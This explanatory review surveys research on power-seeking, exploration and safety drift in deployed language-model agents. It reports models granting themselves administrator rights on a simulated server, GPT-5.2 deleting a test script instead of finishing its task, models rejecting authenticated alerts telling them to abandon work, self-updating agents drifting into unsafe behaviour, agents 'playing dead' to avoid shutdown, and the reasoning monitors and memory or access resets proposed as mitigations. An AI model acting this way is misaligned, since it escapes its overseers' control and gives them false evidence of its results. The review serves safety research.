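A language-model agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness, that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. In training, the agent typically attempts one task, receives a score and starts the next task from a clean state. After release, it may handle a long series of unrelated requests from different people while working in the same files and accounts. Its surroundings also change. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a software library whose new version works differently and a user who has moved since the agent stored their details.

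Developers usually keep the weights fixed after release, although some systems continue training. Many agents instead adapt by editing their own harness. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that respond to feedback by rewriting their standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. The edits stay in place for later tasks, including quite different ones.

### Which conditions for capability-seeking are present?

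The theory ties capability-seeking to four conditions. The table compares deployment with ordinary training on separate tasks.

| Condition | Ordinary training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| benefits last long enough to repay the effort | rarely, because each task starts afresh | often, because files and accounts persist |
| the agent remembers earlier tasks | usually not | increasingly |
| later tasks give credit to earlier actions | usually not | only if training continues and is set up to do so |
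| unknown future tasks arise in the same surroundings | rarely | often |

Preparing for later tasks is therefore often useful in deployment, but ordinary training does not reward it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used a method in which a model attempts the same problem several times, and training favours the attempts that score above their average. Steps that would help only with the next problem do not raise an attempt's score and may lower it. LaMer also gives an attempt credit for the results of later attempts, but only at the same task.

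An agent might still prepare for later tasks without such training. It may have learned from human writing that people do so, or its instructions may give it a goal that spans several tasks. Finding out whether an agent does this requires testing its behavior.

### Power-seeking on a simulated server

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux server. In each run, a model worked through ten tasks, such as setting up remote login or creating a user account. The server and the conversation carried over between tasks, and the model could see the names of the tasks to come. Each model did ten runs in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

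The researchers counted an action as power-seeking if the model acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what its task required. For example, a model asked to create an account with access to the logs might also give itself permanent administrator rights. Another language model read the records and flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them. Corrected for false alarms, the rates of power-seeking ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

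Gemini's high rate seems partly due to confusion. The model treated the list of upcoming tasks as permission to start them, and guessed their requirements from their names. More generally, power-seeking was most common when a model was struggling. The rate was 8.7 per cent in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0 per cent in tasks that took five or fewer. This fits agents seeking extra access to get past a current obstacle better than agents preparing for later tasks, although the experiment did not separate the two.

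In two of the four conditions, the instructions warned that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests. The threat did not raise the overall rate of power-seeking, but Claude Opus 4.6 often responded by going back to repair earlier tasks it had failed, and gave the 70 per cent threshold as its reason. An instruction can therefore make an agent work across tasks, whether or not its training rewarded actions in one task for their effects on another.

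Azarm and colleagues used the same tasks in the same order every time, so their results cannot show whether a more changeable workload would have produced more power-seeking. They also point out that ten short tasks may be too few for the advantages of power to build up.

### Curiosity and power-seeking in 13 models

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models for misaligned motives, including curiosity and power-seeking. One curiosity test gave the models ambiguous requests and measured how often they asked for clarification. The other made them choose between exploring something unknown and avoiding a safety risk. One power-seeking test had the models describe how they would act in situations where they had no task to complete. The other had them plan a task under increasing pressure and measured how often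 their plans gathered resources or increased their own power.

Curiosity scores were generally low, while power-seeking scores were higher and varied considerably between models. In the three models that could run with or without a reasoning step, reasoning raised the average score for misaligned motives by 18 to 33 per cent.

The curiosity score is hard to interpret as a measure of risk because asking for clarification is often the right thing to do. Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know which of two desks a parcel is for. Guessing earns 0.5 units on average, while asking earns 0.9 if the delay loses 0.1. A robot that asked would still get a higher risk score on the first test, because that score doesn't depend on whether the answer was worth the delay.

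Huang and colleagues multiplied each model's scores for motive, capability and evading monitoring. The product correlated with how often the model failed in 400 simulated incidents (r = 0.84). But some of these incidents included instructions that pushed the model towards harm, such as hiding a copy of malicious code before deleting the original. The correlation is therefore better evidence of how models behave under such instructions than of how often they seek power unprompted.

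### Language models in changing bandits

Bandits measure exploration more directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, gave several models a four-armed bandit whose average payouts drifted over 300 rounds. An arm's expected distance from its long-run level halved about every 42 rounds, so what a player learned about an arm stayed useful for a while. The researchers compared the models with 31 people who had played the same game. They fitted each player's choices to a formula in which the chance of picking arm k is proportional to

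exp(β[Qₖ + φSₖ + ρrₖ]).

Qₖ is the payout the player expects, Sₖ is how uncertain that estimate is, and rₖ is 1 if the player picked the same arm last time. If φ is positive, the player seeks out arms it knows little about. The parameter β measures how closely choices follow these values, and ρ measures how strongly the player tends to repeat its last choice.

In a two-armed bandit with fixed payouts, models that reasoned before choosing reached human levels of φ, but in the drifting bandit they stayed well below human levels. Some models had a negative φ, meaning they avoided uncertain arms. The drifting payouts may not be the cause of the difference, because the drifting bandit also had more arms and many more rounds. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

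Other tests of adaptation give mixed results. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models at their least random settings switched arms after only 1 to 10 per cent of losses, though the bandits were fixed, so staying put was often correct. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a model trained to imitate people's choices in psychology experiments, on a bandit whose good and bad arms swapped after 50 trials. Centaur never switched in some runs. But *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models adapted to feedback faster than people in a card-sorting game with unannounced rule changes. Players in the card game learn after every move whether they were right, while a bandit's rewards are noisy, which may explain part of the difference.

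*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) applied the card-sorting idea to scheduling meetings, a task closer to real work. Four agents had three groups of tools, and only one group worked at a time. Over 90 turns, the group that worked could change without warning at set points, while in matching control runs it stayed the same. After a change to a group that had never worked before, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed its task on 39 per cent of turns and GPT-5.5 on 87 per cent.

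GPT-5.5 managed this largely by calling several groups at once, so it didn't have to detect a change to get the work done. But it made many unnecessary calls. Even when the working group stayed the same at turn 40, about half of its calls after that went to groups that didn't work.

### Training on rules that change more or less often

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues came closest to varying the amount of change in training. They trained small language models from scratch on text games in which, for example, a key opens a locked chest 80 per cent of the time. In some games the rule has changed, so the key never works and a different tool does. Some rules changed in 5 per cent of cases and others in 30 per cent. The key might therefore fail by bad luck or because the rule has changed.

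After further training by reinforcement learning, the models chose the other tool after one failure 10 per cent of the time if the rule had rarely changed in training, and 84 per cent of the time if it had often changed. More frequent change made them give up a familiar action sooner. This is evidence about responsiveness, not capability-seeking, because the models gave up no expected reward to learn anything. The percentages are also the chance that a rule differs at the start of a game. The rules never changed during a game, so the experiment did not vary the change rate h.

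### Safety drift in agents that update themselves

Das and colleagues tested whether an agent becomes less safe when it edits its own harness. They built a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, an agent first worked on five tasks and could update itself after feedback. The researchers then switched off updating and gave it five test tasks, all of which it could complete safely. An otherwise identical agent that had never updated itself did the same test tasks.

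Across three models, the self-updating agents completed 47.2 per cent of the test tasks, against 35.7 per cent for the agents without updates. The self-updating agents also behaved unsafely in 43.9 per cent of the tests, while the others never did. This difference is partly due to the researchers repeatedly revising the tasks to find cases where only the self-updating agent behaved unsafely. Across all the versions they tried, the rates of unsafe behaviour were 32 per cent with updates and 24 per cent without, which is a better estimate of the effect.

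Most of these failures came from applying a useful lesson too widely. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only if the caller asked it to. Others applied a rule that suited one task to every task.

Memory alone can have similar effects. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an agent that stores exchanges that earned good feedback and retrieves them for similar requests. According to *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), safety can then decline abruptly after particular incidents.

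*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) summarises a simulation by Lam and colleagues, which modelled an agent's behavior as a random process shifted by each new experience. Behavior drifted from its starting point at a rate proportional to the variance of the experiences, and had moved substantially after about 1,000 interactions. The survey presents that number only as an order of magnitude. A model of this kind largely assumes the link between variance and drift that it reports. Varied experience also differs from frequent change, because an agent can meet a wide variety of tasks in a world that never changes.

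None of these studies varies how often an agent's environment changes and then measures how much the agent explores, improves itself or seeks power, so the direct link is untested in deployed agents. Researchers could run a first test in SysAdmin by keeping its ten tasks and persistent server, hiding the list of upcoming tasks, and varying only how often the server's tools and permissions change. They would then count the preparations an agent makes for later tasks and record whether each involves information, skills or access.

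### When training and deployment do not match

An agent's habits may suit the amount of change it met in training but not the amount it meets afterwards. The locked chest shows that the mismatch can be harmful in both directions. If a share ν of chests have changed, the chance that a particular chest has changed after one failed attempt with the key is

π = ν / (ν + 0.2(1 − ν)).

If the agent has one attempt left, the other tool works with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π).

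| Share of chests that have changed | Chance of success with the key | Chance of success with the other tool |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 63 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 25 per cent | 68 per cent |

An agent that learned to try the key again in the first setting, or to switch at once in the second, will usually fail in the other setting.

Training in a stable environment may also leave the agent with little ability to switch. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made switching rarer in the games their models first learned from. When the models had seen a switch in one of every 23 relevant decisions, 9 of 10 reinforcement-learning runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch, but none of 90 runs did when the rate was one in 232 or lower. Training also removed a quarter to a half of the models' small remaining tendency to switch, because the key still earned most of the rewards.

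Whether a run learned to switch depended on the number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of chests have changed and that each attempt on a changed chest has a 2 per cent chance of switching and winning. Then 102,400 attempts produce about 99 successful groups if the groups have four attempts each, but only about 20 if they have 256, because most of the successes fall in the same few groups. A developer could therefore give the agent enough experience of change by training for longer or by using smaller groups. For a switch that no run had learned, four to eight times as much training was enough for 15 of 20 runs to learn it.

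In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) considers changes that an agent could not have foreseen. Training on many variations can make an agent robust, so that its existing behavior still works after a change. But no training set covers every change, so some agents also need to adapt by learning afterwards. Balloch cites a strategy that beat the Go program KataGo in 14 of 15 games. KataGo did not learn between games, so it could not adapt to the strategy.

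In Balloch's experiments, agents keep learning after their environment changes. In one, a door that used to open with a yellow key now needs a blue one. In another, lava that used to end the game becomes safe to walk on, which opens a shortcut. The agent soon discovers the first change because its old plan fails. It may never discover the second because the old route still works as well as before, and only some agents found the shortcut. Agents generally adapted best with methods that made them act more randomly or deliberately try varied behavior. A language-model agent with fixed weights could miss an improvement in the same way if it never retries a tool that once failed.

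In the opposite mismatch, an agent trained in a changeable environment and deployed in a stable one makes unnecessary checks and distrusts evidence that is still good. Lange and Sprekeler's agents kept the strategies that suited their training lifetimes even when their lifetimes changed, so a stable environment may not be enough to correct these habits.

Safety in one environment also may not carry over to another. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that shuts down in one environment will also do so in a slightly different one. Suppose every policy within ε of the best possible reward shuts down within N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best then shuts down within N + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead" by entering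 a state that closely resembles shutdown but from which it can return. Adding such a state can remove the guarantee even if the change to the environment is arbitrarily small. The result also has little bearing on large changes, such as giving an agent a powerful new tool.

### Agents that cause the change themselves

An agent causes some of the changes it encounters. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues described hidden incentives for a learning system to alter the inputs it receives. For example, a news service can get more clicks by predicting its readers' tastes better or by making those tastes more predictable. Krueger and colleagues found that adding meta-learning could bring out such an incentive in a learner that otherwise pursued only immediate reward. Meta-learning adds an outer loop that compares results over a longer period, so it can favour versions of the learner that have changed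 their own future inputs.

Self-updating agents change their own future inputs, because each edit to their memory or tools becomes part of what they later read. Das and colleagues' results suggest that these edits can cause harm even when the agent has no incentive to cause it. The agents were responding to feedback on the current task, and the damage appeared in later tasks.

Agents can also change how their success is measured. In one of Azarm and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.2 spent 15 turns trying to set up a server for storing code, then deleted the test script. The researchers classed this as gaming the task, not power-seeking, but it is still relevant to how agents respond to a difficult environment, because the agent changed its surroundings instead of improving its own performance. If agents get the same credit for both, training gives them no incentive to learn rather than interfere.

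### Resetting memory

If an agent forgets everything between tasks, it can't build up information or learned habits, good or bad. In one test in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, models behaved unsafely when their memory held certain records of past experience, but never when they had no memory. Erasing memory also discards useful lessons, and how much the agent loses depends on how quickly its environment changes.

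Suppose an agent writes a useful note just after a reset. Before each later task, there is a probability h that a change makes the note worthless, and the next reset comes after R tasks. The agent then gets a share

1 − (1 − h)^R

of the use it could have expected from the note without resets. If resets come every 20 tasks, it keeps about 99 per cent when h is 0.2, but only about 10 per cent when h is 0.005. Regular resets therefore lose little in a fast-changing environment, where most notes would soon be out of date anyway, and a great deal in a stable one.

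Clearing an agent's memory does not undo what it has done elsewhere, such as creating accounts or leaving programs running. An operator who wants to prevent a build-up of power therefore also has to reset the agent's access.

A milder option is to store each lesson with the circumstances in which it applies. Das and colleagues found that many memory failures began when an update dropped this context. They also tested a monitor that read the agent's reasoning before its answers were sent. It caught 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. The monitor worked less well when the fault was in a tool, because the agent's reasoning could then look harmless.

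### Limiting credit across tasks

Developers could also make sure training never rewards an action for its effect on later tasks. This would remove one direct pressure to gather resources, but also the reward for useful preparation, such as documenting a system for the next user.

Developers can also easily undo the limit by accident. If a company trains several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best results over a month, that selection acts as an outer loop that gives credit across tasks. Instructions can have a similar effect, as the 70 per cent threshold did for Claude Opus 4.6. A short credit horizon also does not guarantee short-sighted behavior, since Rentschler and Roberts's bandit agents kept exploring without credit for later episodes.

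### Telling the agent that the world has changed

An agent that knows when its tools have changed needs fewer checks. Operators often don't know when that happens, so Ye instead gave agents a general instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch to another group of tools after a failure. The table gives the accuracy score, which is high only if, after every change, an agent sends most of its calls to the group that works.

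| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The two more capable models improved greatly, so they could already adapt but did not by default. The instruction suited this test particularly well because a failed call always meant the agent had chosen the wrong group. Real tools also fail by chance, so switching after one failure can be a mistake, as it is with the locked chest if only 5 per cent of chests have changed.

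An announcement works only if the agent believes it. During SysAdmin runs, researchers sent the model a security alert telling it to abandon its task. The alert included a code that the model's instructions had told it to expect. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts as attempts at manipulation, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs. The models had some reason to be suspicious, because the alerts arrived as ordinary user messages, which an attacker could also send. Operators who want to announce changes need a channel that the agent can verify.

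### Paying for information but not for resources

A more selective approach is to reward an agent for gathering information but not for collecting money, permissions or computing power. The theory offers some support for treating information and resources differently, because resources often stay useful after a change that makes information out of date. An agent would also need resources to resist correction.

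The reward would have to depend on whether the information improves a decision. An agent rewarded for every surprise would keep watching things that vary at random, much as Thompson sampling kept tossing the second coin in Liu and colleagues' game. Howard's measure avoids this problem, but developers rarely have the model of the task needed to calculate it. They could approximate it by letting an agent investigate for a few steps and comparing its results with those of an identical agent that didn't investigate.

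Information and resources also overlap. A password is both, and Azarm and colleagues count unnecessary data collection as resource acquisition. Operators could let agents read what they need with permissions that expire when the task ends. The agent would then have to ask for access repeatedly, which slows it down and takes up people's time.

Agents need some resources for ordinary work. A delivery robot with no reason to charge its battery, for example, will eventually run out of power. The building's owner could schedule the charging or, in line with Krakovna and colleagues' comparison with a default policy, reward the robot for keeping its battery at the usual level but not for exceeding it. None of the experiments described here trained an agent under such a scheme, so it is not known whether an agent rewarded only for information would still seek resources to get more information.
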